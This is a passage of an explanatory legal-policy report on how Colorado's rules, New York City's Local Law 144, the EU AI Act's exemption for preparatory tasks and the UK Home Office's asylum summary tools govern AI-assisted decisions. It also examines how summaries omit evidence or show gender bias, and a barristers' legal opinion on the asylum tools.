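The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, but they were not yet final in early December. In the passages Staney quotes, the presumption applies once a deployer has reviewed a score or recommendation about someone "before or during the decision-making process". The conditions he describes no longer include agreement with the outcome. Instead, a deployer can use the fact that its decision was inconsistent with the output as evidence. Crenshaw therefore seems to have won a change of wording that widened the presumption for employers.

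In one of the adopted examples, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The rules create a presumption that the score materially influenced the decision, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top-ranked candidate without looking at anything else cannot rebut the presumption.

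Colorado's rules also require evidence that the person "had the time reasonably necessary" for an independent review. They are better on this point than the British regulator's criteria, which don't mention time.

They help less with the choice of evidence. The review must cover substantial information "other than the ADMT output", but the surgeon's letter seems to qualify even if Mr Firth found it through a link in the summary.

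### What a covered deployer has to do

A deployer must give notice before using a covered tool, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer has thirty days to send them a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's part in it. The person can then ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and the kinds and sources of personal data it used. They can have inaccurate data corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. Developers and deployers must keep records for at least three years.

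The August draft would have required deployers to explain how the tool materially influenced the decision. Explaining this is feasible for a score with known weights but much harder for a language model.

The most useful right for someone in Ms Rudd's position is "meaningful human review" after an adverse outcome. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, and may not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also consider "relevant, available primary evidence", which would include the physiotherapist's note. According to Staney, the adopted rules add that AI "may not assist" in the review, and they give the deployer 45 days to finish it. A reviewer who had to read the records without the summary would have a reasonable chance of finding page 812.

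However, the deployer only has to offer this review "to the extent commercially reasonable", and only if a covered tool materially influenced the decision. Because the Act excludes the tool that summarised the file, the person who most needs someone to reread the file may have no right to this review.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. If he thinks a violation can be corrected, he must normally give the deployer sixty days to correct it, except where the violations were knowing or repeated. The Act creates no new right for individuals to sue. For the 2026–27 budget year, the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the Act, assuming the work would require another 0.4 of a full-time post.

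### What happened when New York employers judged for themselves

A practical weakness of rules that depend on influence is that the organisation using the tool is usually the first to judge whether they apply, and often the only one. The best evidence of the effects comes from New York City, which began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Employers who use a covered tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. An employer who concludes that its tool does not "substantially assist" its decisions doesn't have to do any of this or publish that conclusion.

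For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant would, for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

These 373 employers did not necessarily all break the law. Some probably used no such tool. Others may have used one and decided, rightly or wrongly, that a recruiter's judgment counted for more. The title refers to this problem, since an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether an employer broke the law or was never covered by it. The study is strong evidence that applicants can't use the law to find out which employers rely on these tools, though it is weak evidence about the rate of violations.

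New York's state comptroller later examined the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The responsible department had received two complaints in two years. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

These are potential cases, and 32 companies are a small sample. But both sets of reviewers examined the same companies under the same law, and one found at least seventeen times as many problems as the other. Part of the gap may be due to how thoroughly each set looked. The low number of complaints is easier to explain, because a candidate who receives no notice has little reason to suspect that a tool was used.

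Colorado's presumption deals with some of this, because an employer can't avoid the rules merely by asserting that a person had the final say. But it still relies on deployers to admit that they use a covered tool, and on an office with less than half an extra staff post to find those that don't admit it.

### One summary under six wordings

To compare the wordings, suppose the summary of Ms Rudd's file had ended with one more line: "Suggested outcome: refuse, because the claimant can do seated work." Mr Firth is trained to use the tool and has full authority over the claim. He reads the two pages and the suggestion, opens the surgeon's letter from a link, and refuses the claim twenty minutes later.

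The table is based only on the wording of each trigger and leaves out limits on who must comply. Neither California's regulations nor New York City's law actually covers a benefits agency.

| Rule | Trigger | Summary with a suggested outcome | Summary alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | "replace or substantially replace" | Probably not, because Mr Firth was involved | No |
| M-25-21 | "principal basis" | Probably | Arguable |
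| New York City | "substantially assist or replace" | Yes, if the suggestion counted for more than any other factor | No |
| Colorado | "materially influence" | Presumed, unless the agency rebuts it | Probably not |
| Australia | "substantially and directly related" | Probably | Probably |
| Canada | "assists or replaces" | Yes | Yes |

The answer under California's rules is less certain than it looks, because the reviewer must analyse the output and "any other relevant information", which plainly includes the physiotherapist's note. If "any" meant "all", almost nobody who relied on a summary would count as involved. A regulator would more likely accept a reasonable review of the file, so Mr Firth's twenty minutes might be enough.

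Under the federal memorandum, the suggestion could readily count as a principal basis of the refusal, since Mr Firth adopted both the outcome and the reason for it. If the summary had not included the suggestion, the agency could argue that the medical evidence was the basis and the summary only a way of reading it. Ms Rudd could answer that he read hardly any of the evidence. The memorandum's wording supports her argument, because it refers to an output and does not require a recommendation, but an agency that classifies its own tools has little reason to accept it.

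Without the suggestion, New York's law does not apply, because it covers simplified outputs such as scores, classifications and recommendations, and the assistant has produced only two pages of prose about someone's operation. The suggestion matters in Colorado for a similar reason. With it, the assistant has produced a recommendation about an individual, an official has reviewed it, and the agency has to show that he exercised independent judgment. Without it, the agency can rely on the exclusion for tools used solely to summarise, unless Ms Rudd persuades someone that the summary also contained an inference.

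The Australian and Canadian answers probably stay the same because neither rule requires the tool to propose anything. Preparing most of what an official will read about a claim is closely related to deciding it, and it certainly assists the official's judgment. An Australian agency might argue that "directly" excludes background work, and a court could agree if the official had also read the file.

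Colorado's line has some merit. An agency can see whether its software prints a suggested outcome, but it would have to study each official's habits to learn how much a summary influenced them. Summaries are also very common, so a personal notice after every refusal that involved one might soon become a standard paragraph that claimants skip.

But the agency could remove the suggested outcome with a small change to the assistant's instructions, and its duties under Colorado's Act would probably end. Mr Firth would then need a few seconds to work out for himself that someone who "can sit and walk unaided" can do seated work.

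## The EU AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks

Colorado's Act covers an output only if it influenced a decision. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, instead starts with a list of high-risk uses, such as evaluating whether someone qualifies for a benefit, and exempts tools that perform only certain limited tasks within them. One exemption is for preparatory tasks, meaning work done before a case is assessed that is not supposed to affect the substance of the assessment. Whether the Act covers the summary of Ms Rudd's file depends largely on that exemption.

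The high-risk rules, including this exemption, do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. This regulation is separate from the proposal to amend Article 22 of the GDPR.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, gives the most detailed account of the exemption. The guidelines are not binding, since only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but regulators will probably start from them. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and said it would adopt a final version by the end of 2026. It does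 not seem to have adopted one by early December, so the draft's examples could still change.

### The list of high-risk uses

Annex III of the Act lists specific uses in eight areas. For officials with assistants, the important entries cover tools intended to:

- evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits, or grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them
- help authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits
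- help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case.

High-risk tools are legal, but the Act attaches duties to them. Most fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the tool, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The provider must manage the tool's risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. Deployers also have duties. A public body must tell people that it uses such a tool in decisions about them and assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the tool. The Commission is consulting on a template for that assessment until 15 January 2027, as Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

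A tool stays on the Act's high-risk list even when an official is involved. The European Commission looks only at the tool's intended purpose, and it notes that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk tools. If the assistant is meant to evaluate whether Ms Rudd qualifies, it is high-risk however carefully Mr Firth reviews her case. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, his careful review would remove the protection.

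A provider cannot exempt a tool "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Human involvement can matter only as evidence of what the tool does, for instance by showing that a person had finished the work before the tool polished it.

### The four exempt tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a tool that would otherwise be high-risk if its provider intends it for any one of four tasks. A tool that qualifies is exempt even if some risk remains, because nobody has to assess separately whether it is dangerous. The European Commission reads the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also reads them in light of the article's opening words, under which an exempt tool does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Recital 53 defines such a tool as one that has no impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of the decision.

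A tool may perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories or spotting duplicates, even in the middle of an assessment. A visa office could use software that files scanned papers in fixed folders such as "identity documents". The software may not mark papers as useful or less useful, because that is a value judgement about the evidence.

A tool may also improve the result of something a person has already completed, for example by correcting the grammar of a finished decision, as long as it does not materially change the result. The Commission's examples include a tool that compares a judge's draft with the case file and points out facts the draft does not address. If Mr Firth had written the refusal himself, a tool like that might have helped Ms Rudd by pointing him to page 812. But when the assistant writes the draft, there is no completed human work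 to improve.

Tools that detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, can qualify too. An agency might compare its finished eligibility checks with earlier ones and ask an official to look again at any that differ from the usual pattern. The tool can have a larger role here than under the other conditions, but a person has to review the case properly before anything changes.

The exemption for preparatory tasks covers work such as indexing, searching and linking documents. Recital 53 requires the possible impact on the later assessment to be "very low". According to the Commission, whether a task qualifies depends on its role in the process and how close it comes to the final human decision. A preparatory task may produce general input, such as references to the relevant law, but not a specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case.

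A tool that profiles people cannot use any of the four exemptions. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which includes evaluating someone's health or reliability. According to the Commission, an evaluation always involves some prediction, assessment or judgement, and simply sorting people by age or height does not necessarily count as profiling. Stating in the draft refusal that Ms Rudd "remains capable of seated work" means assessing her health, which would probably be profiling. Copying a surgeon's opinion into a summary probably would not be, but that is less clear if the assistant merges several clinicians' notes into one conclusion.

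A tool can lose the exemption for evaluating the personal characteristics of officials as well as those of claimants. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that looks for unusual recruitment decisions loses its exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Software that an agency uses to identify caseworkers who approve drafts too readily could lose the exemption for the same reason.

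### Where the Commission draws the line

The European Commission gives many examples, and several of them form natural pairs.

| Setting | Exempt or not on the list | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Chatbot that gives a case handler facts, such as the claimant's age | Chatbot that answers legal questions about the claim |
| Benefits | Summary of medical reports, if the case handler reviews the reports | Recommendation on eligibility |
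| Benefits | Sending an application to the right office | Prioritising applications by eligibility |
| Asylum | Neutral summary of an interview | Summary that assesses credibility or links statements to the law |
| Asylum | Marking word-for-word differences between two statements | Labelling the differences as credibility concerns |
| Courts | Searching documents and case law | Drafting judgments |

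Document search is generally not on the AI Act's list of high-risk judicial uses, because the Commission does not regard mere retrieval as researching or interpreting the facts and the law. This differs slightly from being exempt, since providers must still register exempt tools.

Most of the pairs separate reporting from evaluating. An interview summary could record that an applicant left home after the police arrested her brother. It would lose the exemption if it added that this supports a fear of persecution for her political opinions, because that would link her statement to the law.

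The draft refusal in Ms Rudd's claim is clearly high-risk because it recommends an outcome. The answer about seated work is harder to classify. Unlike the GDPR and Colorado's law, the AI Act is not limited to personal data, so it could cover this answer. The Commission exempts a tool that gives officials "references to the relevant legal provisions" and general information, but treats a chatbot as high-risk if its legal answers are "personalised to the specific case".

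Mr Firth's question described Ms Rudd's situation without naming her, and the assistant gave him an answer as well as a link. A regulator could reasonably treat the assistant as high-risk if the provider intended it to answer such questions while officials decide claims. It would be odd if the classification depended on whether he had typed her name, since the same incomplete answer would have misled him either way.

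The chatbot that supplies facts may have to choose between sources that disagree. A claimant's age has one correct answer, but if Mr Firth asked how long Ms Rudd can sit, the assistant might report the surgeon's view, the physiotherapist's, or both. That choice could settle the claim, even though he asked about a fact and the assistant gave him existing information without evaluating her eligibility.

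### Can a summary be neutral?

A summary can avoid loaded words and legal conclusions fairly easily, but it cannot avoid leaving things out.

According to the European Commission, a tool that organises an asylum file is exempt if it does not rank the papers by importance or omit any. The Commission also says that a tool that extracts travel data from a phone has to provide all of the location data "without preferring one piece of information over another". A summary that met these conditions would be about as long as the file. The assistant included the surgeon's letter in its summary and left out the physiotherapist's note, which separated useful evidence from less useful evidence as effectively as a label would have.

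Even so, the Commission exempts tools that summarise medical reports for decisions on healthcare benefits, reasoning that the tool only summarises and the case handler "must review the relevant information in the reports" before deciding. Ms Rudd is claiming a disability benefit, but her situation is very similar. Mr Firth cannot know which information is relevant until somebody has read the file. The summary saves him little time if he reads all 1,140 pages, but if he reads only the pages it links to, he finds the surgeon's letter and misses page 812.

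This example is also hard to reconcile with the rule that a provider cannot exempt a tool merely by requiring human involvement. Perhaps the Commission means that summarising is a limited task even without the review, which is an extra safeguard. But the official in the example uses the summary as "the basis for their decision". That does not sound like a very low impact, especially since researchers have measured errors and bias in generated summaries.

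The Commission's example of a tool that transcribes and summarises a conversation between a claimant and a case handler is more convincing. The tool is exempt if the case handler was present and can check the summary. Having heard the conversation, the case handler would probably notice if the summary left out something the claimant had stressed. A colleague who was not there could not check it in the same way. Yet the exemption for neutral summaries of asylum interviews applies regardless of who reads them.

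The Commission is more cautious about courts. A tool that transcribes hearings is not on the list, but it may be if it also summarises or selects the key arguments. The judicial entry expressly covers interpreting facts, which may explain part of the difference. Still, selecting key arguments for a judge is much the same task as selecting key medical findings for Mr Firth.

A better test would be what the official is likely to read besides the summary. Summarising a three-page letter is preparatory on any view if the letter is attached. Summarising 1,140 pages for an official who will read two of them is closer to assessing the evidence, even if every sentence of the summary is neutral.

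### When one assistant does several tasks

The European Commission treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. This includes agentic systems, in which AI programs carry out a series of linked actions. Splitting a system into harmless-looking parts does not exempt it, because regulators should assess the parts together. A part keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to outputs that materially influence the case.

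For asylum, the Commission says that if a single assistant steers the analysis of eligibility, none of its modules can use the exemption, including those that would qualify for it if they were separate products. In a similar example for courts, a system extracts the facts from similar claims, searches for earlier decisions and proposes text for the judgment. Extracting the facts could be exempt if the system did nothing else, but the complete system is high-risk.

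This approach would help Ms Rudd. Her agency's assistant wrote the refusal from its own summary, so the summary fed a high-risk output and the whole assistant would be high-risk. The provider would have to deal with the risk that summaries omit important evidence, even though a product that only produced the same summary might be exempt.

The approach works less well when a person copies text from one tool to another. Suppose the agency buys a summariser from one company and a drafting tool from another, and Mr Firth pastes the summary into the drafting tool. Neither company intended the combination. If the agency designed this routine, a regulator could treat the two tools as one configuration. That would be harder if Mr Firth had thought of it himself. In both cases, the physiotherapist's note would be missing from the letter.

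### Intended purpose and repurposed tools

The Act defines a tool's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider must settle this purpose before the tool reaches the market, so Mr Firth's conduct in an individual claim does not change the classification. The test is therefore more predictable than Article 22's, but the provider's description may not match what officials later do with the tool.

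Many office assistants are general-purpose products, sold as help with almost any document. If a provider presents such a tool as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission treats those uses as intended, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough when the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. Read literally, this would make a lot of ordinary office software high-risk, so providers have good reason to exclude such uses clearly in all their materials.

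An agency that disregards a clear exclusion can itself become the provider. Under Article 25 of the Act, this happens if an organisation changes a tool's purpose so that the tool becomes high-risk, puts its own name on a high-risk tool, or substantially modifies one.

Suppose Ms Rudd's agency licenses a general assistant whose provider has consistently ruled out its use for decisions on benefits. The agency then gives all its caseworkers a standard instruction for drafting refusals. This changes the assistant's purpose, so the agency would be responsible for documenting and testing a system it did not build.

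The original provider normally has to help. Since the 2026 amendments, this help has explicitly included technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the original provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its tool into a high-risk system. The exclusion that makes the agency the provider can therefore also free the company that knows how the tool works from having to help.

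Another paragraph of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to have a written agreement. This may give the agency a second way to get the information. The agency would be safer negotiating for this help before it buys the assistant.

The position is less clear if nobody in charge approved the new use. If Mr Firth typed "write a refusal" into a tool the agency had licensed for translating letters, the agency could call it misuse, which the Act distinguishes from intended purpose. That argument would be much weaker if managers knew caseworkers did this every day.

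### The provider assesses its own tool

The provider initially decides whether its tool is exempt. According to the European Commission, the provider must record what the tool is for, why the use is on the list, which exemption applies and why the tool does not profile anyone. It must also register the tool in an EU database. New York City requires less of employers, but entries for asylum tools go into a section of the EU database that the public cannot see.

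The Digital Omnibus on AI kept the registration requirement but shortened the entry. Providers no longer have to summarise their grounds for the exemption or list the member states where the tool is available. The new law still describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But an outsider who looks up a benefits tool will see which exemption the provider claimed without an explanation of why it applies.

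National regulators can request the full assessment, require the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine a provider that misclassified a tool to avoid them. But they need some reason to examine a particular tool, and Ms Rudd cannot complain about a summary she does not know about. Her agency is better placed to check, but the Commission only encourages deployers to consult the database before buying a tool.

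### The case for exempting limited tasks

The main argument for the exemption is proportionality. The entries in Annex III are broad, and in asylum cases they cover early steps such as analysing an interview. Without the exemption, a supplier of translation software could have the same duties as a supplier of a system that recommends refusals. Agencies would pay more for simple tools, and some would probably go back to doing the work by hand.

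That has drawbacks for claimants too. The Commission exempts the translation of applications because it is an unavoidable step that does not decide eligibility. A claimant who waits two months for a human translator may well be worse off than one whose application a machine translated with a small mistake.

The exemption also gives designers a reason to limit what a tool does. A search tool that finds the physiotherapist's note and shows it without comment is easier to exempt than one that tells Mr Firth how much weight to give it, and is probably also better for his judgement.

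These are good reasons to give simple tools fewer duties, but they do not explain why the difference is so large. A high-risk tool must meet the full set of requirements, while an exempt one needs only a written assessment and a database entry. There is no intermediate set of duties that would require a provider to test, for example, how often its summaries leave out evidence that contradicts the rest of the file. The difference between a neutral summary and an evaluative one is quite subtle for so much to depend on it, and the first judgement is made by the provider, which saves money if the tool is exempt.

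### When the rules start

The postponement came partly because the technical standards were not ready. Companies that follow them can presume that they comply with the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

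The rules for the uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

If a high-risk tool is already on the market or in service when the rules start, the Act also exempts it until its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Companies frequently replace the language model inside an assistant, and it is not obvious whether that alone is a significant change in design. If it is not, an agency that introduced its assistant in 2026 could use it to draft refusals like Ms Rudd's for more than three years before the high-risk rules applied.

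## Summaries: what the official does not see

The European Commission would exempt neutral summaries from most of the AI Act's duties, but Mr Firth can't tell whether a summary is neutral by reading it. The assistant reduced Ms Rudd's 1,140 pages to two by selecting, ordering and rewording some facts and leaving out nearly everything else. Any of these steps could affect her claim, and the omissions are the hardest to notice. The summary has no links to facts it leaves out, so Mr Firth would have to search the file for something he doesn't know is there.

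### Invented facts, lost facts and changed emphasis

Suppose the summary had stated that Ms Rudd went back to part-time work in March, although no document in her file mentions this. An invented fact like this, often called a hallucination, could easily lose her the claim. But Mr Firth would have a fair chance of catching it, because the link would take him to a page that doesn't support the statement. Ms Rudd would also notice it if the refusal letter repeated it.

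Mr Firth did not see the physiotherapist's note on page 812 because the summary left it out. Ms Rudd knows the note is in her records, so she may well assume that he read it and preferred the surgeon's opinion. She would then spend her appeal arguing about which clinician was right, instead of objecting that he had seen only the surgeon's opinion.

Now suppose the assistant had included the note but reworded it. "Cannot sit for longer than twenty minutes" might become "reports some discomfort when sitting", at the bottom of the second page. The new wording isn't exactly false, and it has a link, but it gives Mr Firth little reason to click. This change of emphasis removes the one detail he could use to judge whether she could do seated work through a normal day.

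*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion that three barristers wrote for the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group in February 2026, lists several reasons for these faults from the research literature. Language models can concentrate on the beginning and end of a long text and neglect the middle. They can misjudge which facts matter, partly because of the wording of the instruction, and they often miss what a speaker implies. They may also be less accurate about cultures that English-language writing rarely describes.

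### The same care record for a man and a woman

Omissions are difficult to measure because somebody first has to decide what a good summary would have contained. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, avoided this problem by changing one detail in a record and checking whether the summary changed too.

Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, started with texts from one London local authority in which social workers described older people's care needs. A language model wrote a second version of each with the gender swapped, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and everything else stayed the same. Rickman dropped texts that would not describe a comparable situation after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence. This left 617 pairs, 361 based on texts about women and 256 on texts about men.

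Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Two of the models, BART and T5, dated from 2019 and served as benchmarks. The other two were Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024.

Llama 3's summaries described men and women alike on every measure, while Gemma's differed the most. Gemma's summaries used 15,065 terms for physical health problems when the cases were about men and 14,391 when the same cases were about women. They described men as "unable" to do something 373 times and women 276 times. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "subsequent health complications".

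The differences in Gemma's summaries came mostly from leaving out women's conditions or describing them vaguely, and seldom from making things up. Rickman checked all the models' summaries for 54 medical terms and found 18 cases, out of about 1.6 million possible, in which a term appeared in the summary but not in the original record. An agency that tested Gemma only for invented facts would have found almost nothing wrong.

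The average gap in physical health terms is modest, at under 5%, but a single vague summary could matter a lot to the person it describes. The records were at most 500 words long and the models were fairly small, so the figures are a poor guide to how a current model would handle a file like Ms Rudd's. The more useful finding is that two models from the same year behaved differently on the same records, so an agency has to test the model it uses and test again whenever it replaces that model.

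Rickman compared texts and did not test how readers responded to them. It seems plausible that a care manager would act faster for a man described as having a "complex medical history" than for a woman whose summary began by describing her town house. To test this, a researcher would have to give officials different summaries of the same file and compare their decisions. The UK Home Office came somewhat closer when it compared officials with and without a summary tool.

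### The Home Office's pilots

Someone who claims asylum in Britain must show a well-founded fear of persecution in their own country. The caseworker who decides the claim has to consider what the person said at interview and conditions in that country. A different official may have done the interview.

The Home Office built a tool for each half of this work. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search is a chat-style tool that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in particular countries. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes how the Home Office piloted both in 2024.

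| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the review time, which implies that officials took about 72 minutes to review a transcript without a summary and about 49 minutes with one. Both figures depend on officials logging their own cases accurately. The department chose the participating offices because they were available, so they may not be typical.

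The department reported no effect on the quality of decisions. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions from each group and upheld a similar proportion, and they did not attribute any of the failures to the summary tool. None of the officials interviewed about the summaries thought one had influenced a decision.

However, technical specialists had read every summary before any caseworker saw it. They withdrew the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and officials decided those cases in the usual way. The pilot therefore tested summaries that had passed an expert check. It gives almost no evidence about what happens when an official receives a bad one, which is the situation Mr Firth was in.

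Another reason the interviews are weak evidence is that an official can say whether a sentence in a summary was persuasive, but can't report the effect of a fact the summary left out.

Of the 26 officials who used the summaries and answered the survey after the first phase, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. Some complained that it did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. Mr Firth's summary had links, but the pilot's designers had left such references out to keep the pilot technically simple.

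### What the department found after the rollout

In April 2025 the Home Office announced that it would introduce both tools across asylum casework and that they could save "up to an hour per case", according to *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision-making*, from the information service Electronic Immigration Network. That hour is the sum of the two pilots' savings. The department's evaluation had recommended fixing the tools' known limitations before deployment and carrying out a full evaluation afterwards.

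After the summary tool went live in April 2026, specialists no longer read each summary in advance. They checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 45 (22%) failed. A second review covered 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged, and 30 of those failed, as Illingworth reports from the department's replies to freedom of information requests.

Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) estimates that the specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries produced in those months. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, so the group assumed one for each of the roughly 70,000 cases the department handled.

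The group also argues that the tool's error rate has risen since the pilot. Second-stage failures alone make up 15% of the sample, against 9% in 2024, according to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. The comparison is weak, because the specialists may have used different standards in 2024 and may not have picked the 203 summaries at random. But a failure rate of 15% or 22% is worrying whether or not it has risen, because caseworkers now receive the bad summaries too.

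The department's definition of failure also makes it hard to learn how often summaries omit something important. Specialists score each summary on five criteria. According to Illingworth, a summary fails only if it is not useful for getting oriented in the case or if it scores two or below for factual consistency. Another criterion, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a summary cannot fail on relevance alone.

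Ms Rudd's summary might well pass this test, since it is accurate and gives a quick picture of her case. A strict marker could still judge it not useful because it leaves out page 812, but only if the marker had found that page.

Caseworkers can report problems with the summaries to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If about 15% of the live summaries were faulty, caseworkers either missed most of the faults or did not report them. The policy search tool now gets even less scrutiny. According to EIN, Anna Turley, the minister responsible for asylum, confirmed in August that the department had stopped testing it.

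### What it costs to check

The Home Office says its officials still decide asylum claims. A spokesperson told WIRED that the tools only help caseworkers navigate interview records and policy, and "cannot be used in isolation", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Turley's predecessor, Norris, told Parliament in *Asylum* (2026) that officials must read all the evidence in a claim before deciding it. The department's regular quality checks cover whether officials considered every document submitted.

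By contrast, Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a June 2026 briefing, states that caseworkers do not have to check the tools' outputs against the original material. Both accounts could be correct, because an official can read a whole transcript without comparing it with the summary, although an attentive reader would probably notice if the summary had missed something serious.

The barristers doubted that officials could read everything carefully and still save time. Illingworth likewise argues that the 23 minutes saved had been spent reviewing the transcript, so officials save time only to the extent that they read the summary instead.

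That goes slightly too far. People read faster when they already know the outline of a story, and officials in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. They still spent about 49 minutes on each case, long enough to read a good part of a 50-page transcript. But nobody recorded which pages they read, and some of the time saved probably came from skimming.

The pilot's figures give a rough estimate of how long proper checks would take. If checking one summary takes as long as reviewing a transcript without one, about 72 minutes, then checking every summary would take three times as long as the tool saves. Checking one in ten would take an average of about 7 minutes per case, leaving 16 of the 23 minutes saved. At the current rate of about 0.3%, checks average roughly 13 seconds per case. The Home Office could therefore check thirty times as many summaries and still keep most of the saving.

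The department could sample summaries to learn how often the tool fails and in what way, but this would not help a claimant whose faulty summary was not in the sample.

Ms Rudd's file is a harder problem, because reading 1,140 pages at two minutes a page would take 38 hours. No agency will pay for that in every claim, with or without an assistant. But before signing a refusal that depends on her ability to sit, Mr Firth could do a targeted check by searching the file for every mention of sitting, which might take ten minutes.

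The barristers suggested building the tool from the start to produce an index instead of a summary. The index could list, for instance, each paragraph in which an applicant described being tortured. An index can miss things too, but it doesn't reword anything, and the official has to open the source to use it.

Claimants could also do some of the checking. Ms Rudd would need about five minutes to read the two-page summary and would see at once that the physiotherapist's note was missing. The agency would have to wait for her reply and read it, and many asylum applicants would need a translation. Even so, claimants can spot a missing fact with less effort than anyone else.

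It is unclear whether the Home Office's tools save time overall. According to EIN, the Open Rights Group calculated that the department had made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month since April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision had grown by 29%. Changes in staffing, policy or the mix of cases could explain both figures, so they don't show that the summaries slowed the work, but they make it harder to assume that the 23 minutes saved in a pilot are a gain for the whole system. A spokesperson told WIRED that the department had committed to publishing updated evaluations.

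### The legal opinion, ground by ground

Most of the arguments made by the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson concern what the official knew and what the claimant was told, so they could succeed even if a person genuinely made every decision. The barristers did not argue that the tools decide asylum claims. From what they knew, caseworkers did not appear to be handing over their decisions or giving up their independent judgement.

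Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. A state may not send someone to a country where they face a real risk of either, and it must assess that risk independently and rigorously. The barristers thought that officials could use AI and still meet these requirements, given proper safeguards and human review. Without such safeguards, a practice that led officials to overlook important facts would probably not be rigorous enough.

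Public bodies in Britain also have a duty to make reasonable inquiries before they act, called the *Tameside* duty after an earlier case. The opinion applies this duty to the choice of tool. On this view, the Home Office had to assess how often the tools make errors, whether they affect the quality of decisions, whether they are biased, and whether something simpler would work as well. It should then keep monitoring these things. The pilot covered some of them, but the barristers thought it inadequate. For example, they wanted the department to measure quality by whether the tools had picked out the material facts.

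The argument that best fits Ms Rudd's claim is that an official must take all obviously relevant material into account. The barristers did not think it was enough for a tool to have processed that material. An official who properly considers the complete source avoids the problem. But if the official relies on a summary that left out something relevant, the decision may be unlawful, much as a minister's decision may be after an incomplete briefing from civil servants.

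A decision can also be unlawful because it rests on an important factual mistake. The barristers considered this a significant risk because 9% of summaries were withdrawn from the pilot and the summaries had no references to the transcript. This ground applies more easily to invented facts than to omitted ones, since a summary can mislead an official by leaving facts out even if everything in it is correct.

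On procedural fairness, the opinion concludes that asylum seekers have a right to know that the Home Office is using AI in their claims and to see the summaries. Applicants can already obtain the transcript and recording of their interview. The opinion calls the failure to tell them about the AI "likely to be unlawful", which is firmer than its language on most other points.

Data protection law similarly requires personal data to be accurate and gives people rights to know how an organisation uses their data, to see it and to have mistakes corrected. British law allows exceptions where these rights would harm immigration control, but the barristers could not foresee how these exceptions would apply to a summary of someone's own interview.

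The last ground is the public sector equality duty, under which public bodies must consider how their policies affect groups such as women and ethnic minorities. The Home Office had not published its equality assessment, and it acknowledged that the summary pilot was too small to test fully for differences between groups. Rickman's results suggest that such differences are worth testing for even when a tool rarely invents anything.

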